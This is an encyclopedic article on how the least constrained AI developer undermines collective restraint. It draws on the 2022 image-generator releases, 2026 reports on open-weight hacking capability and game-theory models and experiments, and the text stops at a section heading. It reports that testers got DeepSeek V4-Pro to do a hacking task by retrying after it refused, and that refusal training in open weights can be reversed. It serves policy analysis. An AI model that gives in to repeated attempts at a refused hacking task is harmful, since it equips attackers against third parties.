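# The weakest-link problem in AI restraint: how the least constrained capable developer limits what the others can achieve

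## The argument and the words it uses

The weakest-link problem in AI restraint arises when several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can each build a system with a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. If some developers hold theirs back but another releases its own, the public still faces the consequences. On this view, the group's restraint is only as strong as that of its least constrained capable member. Most of the debate concerns very recent or future systems, but an early and fairly mild case from 2022 involves image-generating software.

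### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

On 6 April 2022, Kahn's *Move over, Photoshop* (2022) reported that OpenAI had created DALL-E 2, which produces photorealistic images from written descriptions. OpenAI released the system gradually. The preview began with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to a timeline OpenAI (2022) later published. In May, Jang's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced that OpenAI would add up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, and more as its confidence in the safety system grew. On 20 July, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) promised to invite one million people from the list over the following weeks. The service also rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and its filters blocked violent, adult and political content.

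Other companies had comparable generators. Tiku (2022) reports in the Washington Post article *AI can now create any image in seconds, bringing wonder and danger* that Google would not release or even publicly demonstrate its generators, Imagen and Parti, because of concerns about bias, harassment and misinformation. The start-up Midjourney opened its generator to the public in July with fewer restrictions than OpenAI's.

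Stability AI then released Stable Diffusion, at first only to researchers (*Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*) and then, on 22 August 2022, to everyone. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, called it similar to DALL-E except that "they released the whole thing", so anyone with a good enough graphics card could download the model and run it at home. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a safety filter that was included with the software by default and whose settings users could readily adjust. Tiku reports that within weeks users had made violent and degrading pictures of the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

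OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported that day. VentureBeat mentioned the growing number of more accessible rivals alongside the decision, but the dates do not show that Stability AI forced it. OpenAI had begun inviting its million users a month before the public release of Stable Diffusion. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits sturdier filters and better detection of misuse, and does not mention competitors. A company has its own reasons for leaving competitors out of such a post, so the motive remains uncertain. Stable Diffusion's effect on access is much clearer, because from its release on 22 August the public could make such pictures without OpenAI's filters, whatever limits OpenAI set.

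### Basic terms

Physically, an AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Few organisations can make such a model, but a great many can use one once they have the file.

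Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through the developer's service. Most safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, work only with closed-weight models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains that monitoring, filters and user bans all require control over access. Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, remains in a downloaded model, but people who hold the weights can often reverse it with little effort. AISI did not need to reverse it in V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When the model refused a hacking task, the testers repeated the attempt a few times until it complied.

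The argument uses four more terms. A disruptive capability is an ability, such as autonomous hacking, that could cause great harm if it became widely available before defences adapted. A capable developer is an organisation that can train, copy or otherwise obtain a model with that capability, and release it. The least constrained developer is the capable developer least restricted by its own policies, the law and its circumstances. A restraint regime is any voluntary or legal arrangement under which developers hold back, delay or safeguard their systems.

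### The premises

With these terms the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When one developer releases a model with a disruptive capability, everyone faces the consequences.
2. Nobody can undo the release.
3. Several developers are capable, now or soon enough to matter.
4. At least one of them is not bound: no law, promise or circumstance keeps it from releasing.
5. Therefore the restraint of the others delays the harm but does not prevent it.

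All four premises have empirical content, though in different amounts.

One release reaches everyone partly because files cross borders easily. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. How much harm follows from a release is an empirical question, because it equips defenders too. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes how OpenAI's models broke into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026. Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to analyse the attack because their restrictions blocked such work, so it used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. Openness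 helped the victim in that case, and a full account of any release would have to subtract such benefits from the damage.

A developer can withdraw a closed-weight model within hours, but AISI writes that once a model's weights are public, the options to monitor, control or withdraw it are permanently gone. Barnett goes further and rates even training a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips and no one has found a way to prove to outsiders that every copy has been deleted. But the harm need not last as long as the weights do. For example, a model that finds flaws in today's software is less useful to attackers after the owners repair those flaws.

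The number of capable developers is a question of fact, and the answer changes from year to year. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide, but even at the lower end, new organisations can quickly reach that level. Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a new model on the output of an existing one. According to a 2026 analysis in Just Security, Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, partly by distilling them.

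The fourth premise, that at least one capable developer is not bound, is also empirical, and it is easy to overstate because a developer that is free to release a capability may decide not to. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI removed hacking-related data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and stated that it did not want its open releases to push hacking ability beyond the existing frontier. China's export controls on such tools were then a week-old draft. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, in The Indian Express, reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the precautions. It still outperformed its predecessor, so the precautions slowed the growth of a risky skill without stopping it. The draft law may well have influenced Moonshot, which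 suggests that developers can be bound to different degrees. The argument therefore also needs the assumption that some developer that is free to release such a capability will eventually do so, which is fairly safe with thirty capable developers but may be wrong with three.

People who accept the conclusion draw opposite lessons from it. Schneier dismisses as futile export controls, kill switches, pauses and reserving models for selected users, because any American advantage now amounts to a few months. AISI measured a similar lag in hacking ability, four to seven months, and treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers obtain the same ability without safeguards. Restrictions are futile only if that delay is useless, and the argument does not establish that. Schneier argues more convincingly that restrictions can also keep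 good tools from the defenders who are supposed to benefit from the delay, as Hugging Face discovered.

### Three meanings of "least constrained"

The phrase can refer to three kinds of conduct, and a debate easily slides from one to another.

A developer may release what others withhold, as Stability AI did in 2022 when Google did not release its own image generators. The restraint that fails here is a decision not to publish, and the argument applies in its original form.

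A developer may also release a model with weaker safeguards than other developers use. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by the American developer Anthropic on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). Anthropic found that the model had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it has kept out of general release. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its findings call for some caution. Ding and Anderson add that Zhipu carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. Those steps helped particular defenders in advance but did not limit what later users could do with the weights.

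Finally, a developer may continue to train stronger models while others slow down. The mechanism here is competition, so nobody needs to release anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added this passage in February 2026 and kept it in the July version, along with the remark that the situation had not yet arisen. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, which does not make it false, but the prediction needs independent support.

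The three do not always apply to the same company. A developer that refuses to slow down may never publish its weights, so a ban on open-weight release would not affect it. The label also does not fit one company or country for long. Ding and Anderson report that by November 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had all reduced the offensive hacking ability of recent models, and Alibaba had released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. A list of the least constrained developers from the previous summer would already have needed revision.

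### Why numbers and differences both matter

The weakest-link problem requires several capable developers who differ from one another. It gets worse as their number or their differences increase, because the outcome depends on the boldest developer, not the average. If ten capable developers had the same information, laws, finances and attitude to risk, they would all release or all hold back, so ten would be no more dangerous than one. The problem would also disappear if only one developer were capable, because the views of the rest would make no difference, however much they varied.

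The weakest-link problem can arise without bad intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models agents who all want the common good but judge the value of a harmful step with some random error. In one example, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, but with four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. If the errors were half as large, the chance with four agents would fall to roughly 9%.

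Real developers differ in more than judgement. Google in 2022 had a large established business that a scandal over fake pictures could have damaged, whereas a start-up such as Stability AI still had to build a reputation. Developers may also answer to different governments. A restraint regime can try to make them more alike through common rules and shared information about risks. It can also try to keep the number of capable developers small, for instance by controlling chips, and success at either makes the other less urgent.

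### Which evidence bears on which premise

Records of attacks, and of how quickly defenders repair their systems, bear on whether one release harms everyone. Technical facts about copying and deleting weights bear on whether anyone can undo it. Estimates of training costs can be used to project the number of capable developers, but they rest on uncertain trends. Side-by-side tests of open-weight and closed-weight models are firmer evidence of that number but cover only existing models. Company policies and laws show which developers are formally bound, and conduct under commercial pressure shows how well those limits hold in practice. Game theory and laboratory experiments with people examine what groups do when the least careful member decides the result for all. They therefore bear on the step from the premises to the conclusion, but not on how many AI developers are capable or willing.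 The history of earlier agreements also bears on that step, since it includes groups that had to bind a reluctant member or manage without one, though often over things much harder to copy than a file.

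## What game theory says about restraint among many developers

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Several of its models describe groups in which one member can undo the work of the rest. An early economic model gives fairly optimistic results for such groups, but it leaves out the profit that an AI developer can make by abandoning restraint while others maintain it.

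### The dykes of Anarchia

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island, in a story that Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each islander builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. Once the sea rises above the lowest dyke it floods the whole island, so extra height elsewhere protects nobody. If xᵢ is the height of islander i's dyke, everyone gets the protection

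X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

Economists call this a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level equals the smallest contribution. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to compare it with two other kinds of good. Protection is a summation good when the builders' efforts add up to strengthen a single wall, so the level of protection is X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. It is a best-shot good when the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, so X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

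AI restraint resembles Anarchia if xᵢ stands for how firmly developer i holds back a disruptive capability. The supply of that capability is best-shot, because one developer can provide it to the whole world, whether the product is a beneficial one such as a vaccine or a harmful one such as a tool for breaking into hospitals.

Varian writes the payoff of the first of two islanders as v·P(min(x₁, x₂)) − c·x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the heights of their dykes, P is the probability that the defence holds, v is what a successful defence is worth to this islander, and c is the cost of each unit of height. If the neighbour's dyke is two metres high, a third metre would cost money without adding protection. Stopping at one metre would save money but expose the islander's own house, so it makes sense only for someone who would not want two metres of protection at that price anyway. Each islander therefore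 matches the neighbour, up to the height they would choose if they could set the level for the whole island.

If those personal ceilings are three and five metres, any common height from zero to three metres is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither islander gains by changing only their own choice. Both prefer three metres to any lower common height, but they can get stuck at one metre, or at zero, if each expects the other to build no higher.

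Brooks reproduces a textbook version with two players, A and B. Contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1, and each player receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| A does not | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, so a promise to cooperate is worthless unless somebody enforces it. In Anarchia, a player who expects the other to contribute gets 1 by contributing and 0 by refusing, so two players who trust each other to contribute need no enforcement.

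Contributing requires a lot of trust when the group is large. With two players, it is worthwhile if the other is more likely than not to contribute. With ten, a contributor needs better than even odds that all nine others will contribute, so if they decide independently, each must be about 93% likely to do so. Groups in laboratory experiments often fail at this. Being able to see what others have done helps. Varian shows that when two players move in turn, only the best of the equilibria remains, because the first mover knows that the second will match any contribution up to the second's own limit.

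Differences between the players matter more than the number of players. In Varian's model, the player with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the result. If the players are identical, the best equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, regardless of its size. If costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include a player with a very high cost of effort, which lowers reliability.

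Brooks objects that the island is a poor example of the theory it is meant to illustrate, because an islander can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland side. On a square island with two owners, this means building three side-lengths of dyke instead of two, which costs more but works even if the neighbour builds nothing. The AI equivalent is an organisation that repairs its own software instead of relying on every developer's restraint. A bank can afford much more of this than a village clinic can, so the least constrained developer does not determine everyone's safety to the same degree.

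### When undercutting pays

An islander who neglects a dyke only saves the cost of building it, but a developer that releases a capability while others withhold it may also win their customers and attract investment and publicity. We can model this extra gain by letting contributing mean holding back and giving a prize g to a player who releases alone.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
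| A holds back | 1, 1 | −1, g |
| A releases | g, −1 | 0, 0 |

If g is less than 1, joint restraint is still an equilibrium. If g is greater than 1, A does better by releasing, whatever B does, because A gets g instead of 1 if B holds back and 0 instead of −1 if B releases. The same is true of B. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma in which both players release and get 0, although joint restraint would have given each of them 1.

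Whether AI developers are in Anarchia or in a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how large the prize is compared with each developer's own stake in restraint. That stake is usually small, because most of the damage from a hacking tool falls on other people. The prize varies, and may have been negative for a company in Google's position in 2022.

A legal fine f on a developer that releases alone reduces its payoff from g to g − f, and joint restraint is stable again once g − f is below 1. Varian finds that strict liability, under which a party pays for a failure however careful it was, does not generally work for weakest-link goods. People who expect full compensation for a flood have no reason to maintain their own dykes. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay. Everyone then has a reason to meet the standard if the others do, and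 they can use it to coordinate on one of the many equilibria. Neither fines nor liability rules affect a developer if the court cannot enforce them against it.

### Agreements among unequal members

Payments, like fines, can change a reluctant member's incentives. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) studies agreements over weakest-link goods such as disease control. Each player first decides whether to join. The members then choose the contribution level that is best for them jointly, while each outsider chooses for itself. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

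Identical players need no agreement, because they all want the same level of restraint (assuming they settle on the best equilibrium). Players that differ could gain from one, but only if the least interested player does more than it would like. Without compensation, that player is better off staying out, so every agreement that would raise the shared level is unstable. If members can pay each other, there is always at least one stable agreement that improves on no cooperation.

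An example in the working-paper version, Caparrós and Finus (2016), has four players who value the good with weights of 4, 5, 5 and 10. On their own they would choose levels of 8, 8.33, 8.33 and 9.09, so without an agreement everyone gets 8. The best level for the four together is 8.57. Compared with leaving, the least interested player loses 0.82 by taking part and the middle two lose 0.17 each, while the keenest gains 2.54. The keenest player can therefore compensate the other three and still gain. Without that player, an agreement among the other three is unstable even with payments.

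The agreement raises the sum of the four payoffs only slightly, from 1,024 to about 1,029. Caparrós and Finus find that this is generally the case. Agreements are most stable when most members want similar, fairly modest levels and one member wants much more and can pay. But in such a group the least interested member wants only a little less than most of the others, so cooperation adds little. When one member wants far less than the others, cooperation is much more valuable but also much harder to sustain.

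In AI, the paying member might be a government with a strong interest in delay. The price would probably be higher than the model implies, because an outsider in the model wins no customers by undercutting, whereas a payment to the least constrained developer would also have to cover g. The payment could also encourage other companies to become capable in order to be paid.

Members can also help by making restraint easier. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) examines players who know their own costs but not each other's, and finds that lowering even one player's likely costs benefits everyone. A careful developer may therefore gain by giving its safety tools to a careless rival. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, also by Barbieri and Malueg, shows that players can be better off if they communicate before choosing.

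### The unilateralist's curse

The players in these models know whether the shared good is worth having, but developers often disagree about that. One may regard a release as reckless while another regards it as a service to science. Bostrom and colleagues isolate this problem in their model of well-meaning agents who misjudge an action's value. Each of N agents sees an estimate equal to the true value V plus a random error d, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

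Suppose the action is in fact harmful, so V is negative. An agent wrongly goes ahead if its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. Call the probability of this p. The agent holds back with probability 1 − p, and if the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is 5%, the risk is 14% with three agents, 23% with five and 64% with twenty, even though each agent is as careful as before. The average estimate may be very accurate, but the outcome depends on the highest one, which tends to be further above the truth in a larger group. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins it and pays too much.

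Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done so earlier but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Profit makes the curse worse. Suppose each of the four agents in the paper's example also expects a private gain equal to half the standard deviation of its error. Each agent's chance of wrongly going ahead then rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of them does so rises from 50% to 77%.

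#### Shared errors

The formula assumes that the agents make their mistakes independently, and AI developers probably do not. They read the same papers, hire from the same universities and run similar tests, so if one overlooks a danger, the others may too. If twenty developers with a 5% risk each always made the same decision, the group's risk would be 5%, not 64%. If they all decided alike half the time and independently the other half, it would be about 35%. The 64% is not a reliable forecast, because nobody knows how much real developers' mistakes overlap.

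Although overlap makes a lone mistake less likely, it makes a unanimous one more likely, and consulting the others does not help when everyone is wrong.

#### Agents who allow for the curse

Sensible agents might also notice the problem and correct for it. Suppose five developers each run a test that gives the right answer 75% of the time, and before testing, a release is as likely to be good as bad. One developer gets a favourable result, which on its own means a 75% chance that the release is good. But its decision changes the outcome only if the other four hold back. If they hold back because their tests were unfavourable, the chance that the release is good is only 1 in 28, so the developer should not release.

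If all five followed this reasoning, they would hold back whatever their tests showed. None could then learn anything about the others' tests from their inaction, so each would again have reason to trust its own result. In a stable solution, agents instead act only on unusually strong evidence, or only some of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an agent's estimate of an action's value should be before it acts, assuming that both the true values and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1). A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1. Raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four agents takes a harmful action with a value of −1 from 50% to about 9%.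 The chance that at least one takes a beneficial action with a value of +1 falls only from almost 100% to 94%.

The agents do not need to enforce such a rule. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) considers agents who have the same goals, are equally likely to see any piece of evidence and cannot communicate. It proves that the best strategy they can all share is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can improve the result by departing from it alone. So the curse is much weaker among careful altruists than the simple formula implies.

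AI developers are less likely to make this correction. They would have to know roughly how many others were capable and how unreliable everyone's estimates were, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations. More importantly, the correction serves an agent's interests only if it cares solely about the common good. A developer that would profit from release has much less reason to discount its own optimism.

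#### Votes and vetoes

A vote requires less of the agents' reasoning. If five agents each act on their own estimate of the same harmful action, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. If they hold a majority vote and respect the result, the action goes ahead only when at least three of them are wrong, which happens about 3% of the time. Even letting the tallest agent decide, a rule Bostrom and colleagues discuss half-seriously, would reduce the risk to 16%, because only one agent's error would count.

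Requiring unanimity would further reduce the risk of a harmful release, but it would let a single mistaken agent block a good one. For a good action with a value of +1, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly objecting, so the chance that at least one agent vetoes it is again 58%.

Voting also raises the question of who may take part. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Four agree to accept a majority decision, while the fifth wants to vote but plans to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that excluding the fifth may be fair and may encourage others to accept such votes. But the excluded nation can still act, so a vote protects the group only if every nation able to act accepts losing. National laws have a similar limit, since the most permissive country may allow what the others forbid.

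#### When acting alone was right

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which agents become less willing to act alone. They accept that it might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg, who did the world a service by leaking the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most colleagues with the same access presumably thought a leak would be wrong. In defense of the principle, Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. They also suggest that a vote could include outsiders affected by the decision, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg.

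Their earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), offers two further explanations. Past societies may have put so much pressure on people to conform that the curse pushed behaviour closer to the right level. Removing the curse while that pressure remains could then make matters worse. Alternatively, humanity may have been lucky. If the outcomes of centuries of bold science depended on one another, their success was closer to winning one large bet than to winning thousands of separate ones.

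*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives what is probably the most useful answer for AI. Many institutions let people act on optimistic guesses because somebody else checks the result later. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later testing is meant to find them. The curse matters most where no such check exists, and Armstrong's examples are extreme but unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought future AI would fall into all three categories, though the AI of 2016 did not.

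By this test, a closed-weight release is somewhat like the chemist's drug, but nobody can stop an open-weight release at a later stage. That justifies more caution but does not make every open-weight release a mistake. The formula gives the probability that somebody acts, and when the action is good, having many independent actors is an advantage.

### Unequal risks

The formula can also show how closely a group of developers resembles a chain with one weak link. Let each developer i have its own probability pᵢ of releasing something harmful. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is the product of the individual chances, and the total risk is

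1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

Suppose four developers are careful, with a risk of 1% each, and the fifth has a risk of 30%.

| | Each careful developer's risk | Fifth developer's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 30% | 32.8% |
| The careful four halve their risk | 0.5% | 30% | 31.4% |
| The careful four remove their risk | 0% | 30% | 30.0% |
| The fifth halves its risk | 1% | 15% | 18.3% |

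If the four careful developers behaved perfectly, the total would fall by less than three percentage points, whereas the fifth developer could nearly halve it alone. This is close to a weakest-link problem, and it would be exactly one if the fifth were certain to release, because the others' choices would then make no difference.

Now suppose all five developers have a risk of 5%, for a total of 22.6%. If any four of them halve their risk, the total falls to 14.1%. If only one does, it falls to 20.6%. No developer is the weak link here, and a restraint regime that covered four of the five would be well worthwhile. "Weakest link" is a good approximation only when the developers differ greatly, so people who use the phrase to argue that partial agreements are pointless need to show that such differences exist.

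The careful developers' efforts still have value in the unequal case. Removing one percentage point of risk from the fifth developer lowers the total by 0.96 points, compared with 0.68 for a careful developer. The careful four can lower the total only slightly, mainly because they have little risk left to remove.

The figures can also be used to estimate how long a regime would delay a harmful release. If they are yearly risks that stay constant, the average wait is one year divided by the total risk, or about 3.0 years at the starting point. It becomes 3.2 years if the careful four halve their risk, or 5.4 years if the fifth does so instead. Real risks would not stay constant, because more organisations become capable as training gets cheaper.

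### Racing to be first

So far each developer has decided whether to release something it already has. Developers can also endanger one another by hurrying. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

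capability minus safety, or c − s,

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When the maximum skill level, μ, is large, skill usually decides the race, but when μ is small, a team can overtake most rivals by cutting precautions.

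The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is that the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those its AI is now more dangerous by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

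s = μ/(e·n),

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, so in this case it never falls when a team joins or when enmity grows.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2 their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
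|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. The one exception arises when teams know only their own capability. Strong teams then feel safe enough to be careful, and only weak teams take big risks. If capability counts for a lot, adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

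Throughout the table, risk is lowest when teams do not know their own positions, because they cannot tell when cutting precautions would benefit them. When all capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it can be safe if its lead is large but not if a rival is close.

This is compatible with the advice on the unilateralist's curse, which is to share information, because the two concern different kinds of information. Evidence that a capability is dangerous helps developers correct their mistakes, while news that a rival is three weeks behind gives them a reason to hurry. Developers under a restraint regime might therefore share test results about hazards but keep their progress secret, though the two are hard to separate when the hazard is the capability itself. Secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement would need, as Armstrong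 and colleagues acknowledge.

All the teams in this model have the same goals, and none is unusually reckless. They accept the danger only because their rivals do, so replacing the least careful company with a better one would not end the race. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which is not true of every safety measure, since customers also want systems that work reliably. It also leaves out late releases, because it assumes that only the first AI has any effect. An open-weight model can matter a year after the frontier has moved on if the software it can attack is still in use.

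## Experiments in which the least effort decides the result

In theory, people should cooperate fairly easily in a weakest-link game, because a player gains nothing by doing less than the others. Economists began to test this with real money in the 1980s. Pairs who stayed together mostly cooperated, but large groups fell to the lowest level of effort within a few rounds. Other experiments are closer to AI development in some ways, because any one person can impose a risky event on everybody or, in one experiment, because carelessness helps a player win a race.

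### Weakest links and best shots

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared weakest-link, summation and best-shot goods in two-player games. They expected free riding (benefiting from a good while leaving others to provide it) to be lowest with the weakest-link good and highest with the best-shot good. When the players moved in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions for all three goods. When they chose at the same time, and so had to trust each other, their behaviour moved only part of the way towards the theoretical ideal.

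### Large groups and pairs

The best-known experiments on this kind of trust are those of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes them in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University played the same game for several rounds without talking. In each round every student privately chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

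0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

| Own effort | Lowest is 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | – |
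| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Suppose that in a group of fifteen, thirteen students choose 7, one chooses 4 and one chooses 2. The lowest effort is 2, so the thirteen earn $0.30 each, the student who chose 4 earns $0.60 and the student who chose 2 earns $0.80. Together they earn $5.30, but they would have earned $19.50 if all had chosen 7. Even the student who chose 2 would have earned more, $1.00, by choosing 4. The experimenters then announce that the lowest effort was 2, and anyone who expects another 2 in the next round does best to choose 2 as well.

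The real groups behaved much like this. Their first choices varied widely, but later choices quickly fell. Within ten rounds 72% of the students were down to an effort of 1, which paid $0.70 a round when $1.30 was available. In a few sessions the experimenters announced everyone's choices instead of only the lowest, and this seems to have made little difference.

Some of the same students then played in pairs with the same payoffs. When they kept the same partner, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. Group size explains part of the difference from the larger groups, because relying on fourteen people to choose 7 is much riskier than relying on one. The difference between fixed and changing partners shows that a continuing relationship matters too. It can be worth choosing 7 for a round or two to encourage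 a partner who will still be there afterwards, but in a large group one person's example doesn't raise the minimum as long as anyone else stays low.

In a related series of experiments, payoffs depended on the median effort in a group of nine, not the lowest. Nearly all these groups settled at the median they had started with instead of sliding to the bottom. This suggests that the students in the large groups were not especially selfish or confused. A few cautious choices could pull down the whole group only when the lowest choice counted for everyone.

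A handful of AI developers that watch one another for years are in some ways more like the fixed pairs than the large groups. This comparison becomes less reassuring as the number of capable developers grows.

### Ways to restore high effort

Between two runs of the original game, van Huyck and colleagues removed the charge of $0.10 per unit of effort, so choosing 7 carried no risk. According to Crawford, 84% of the students chose 7 immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round. When the charge returned, 84% were down to 1 within five rounds, even though the groups had just cooperated successfully.

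Smaller groups have kept their gains better. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Brandts and Cooper let groups of four get stuck at low effort and then increased the reward for coordinating. Effort rose, a small increase in the reward worked about as well as a large one, and effort fell little when it was later cut. Their *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007) found that messages from a manager were more effective than higher rewards. In the best messages, the manager simply asked for high effort and pointed out that everyone would benefit.

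In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) started with pairs, which coordinate easily, and slowly added members until there were twelve. Newcomers could see how the group had played before they joined. Some of these groups sustained much higher effort than groups that started with twelve. A restraint regime might similarly begin with two or three developers and admit others once it had a good record. But the experimenter decided when each newcomer entered, whereas a new AI developer can become capable without joining the regime.

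All these remedies work on people who already want the group to succeed but doubt that the others will do their part. A developer that prefers to release needs a different incentive, and assuring it that its rivals will hold back may even make releasing alone look more profitable.

### One person's decision for everyone

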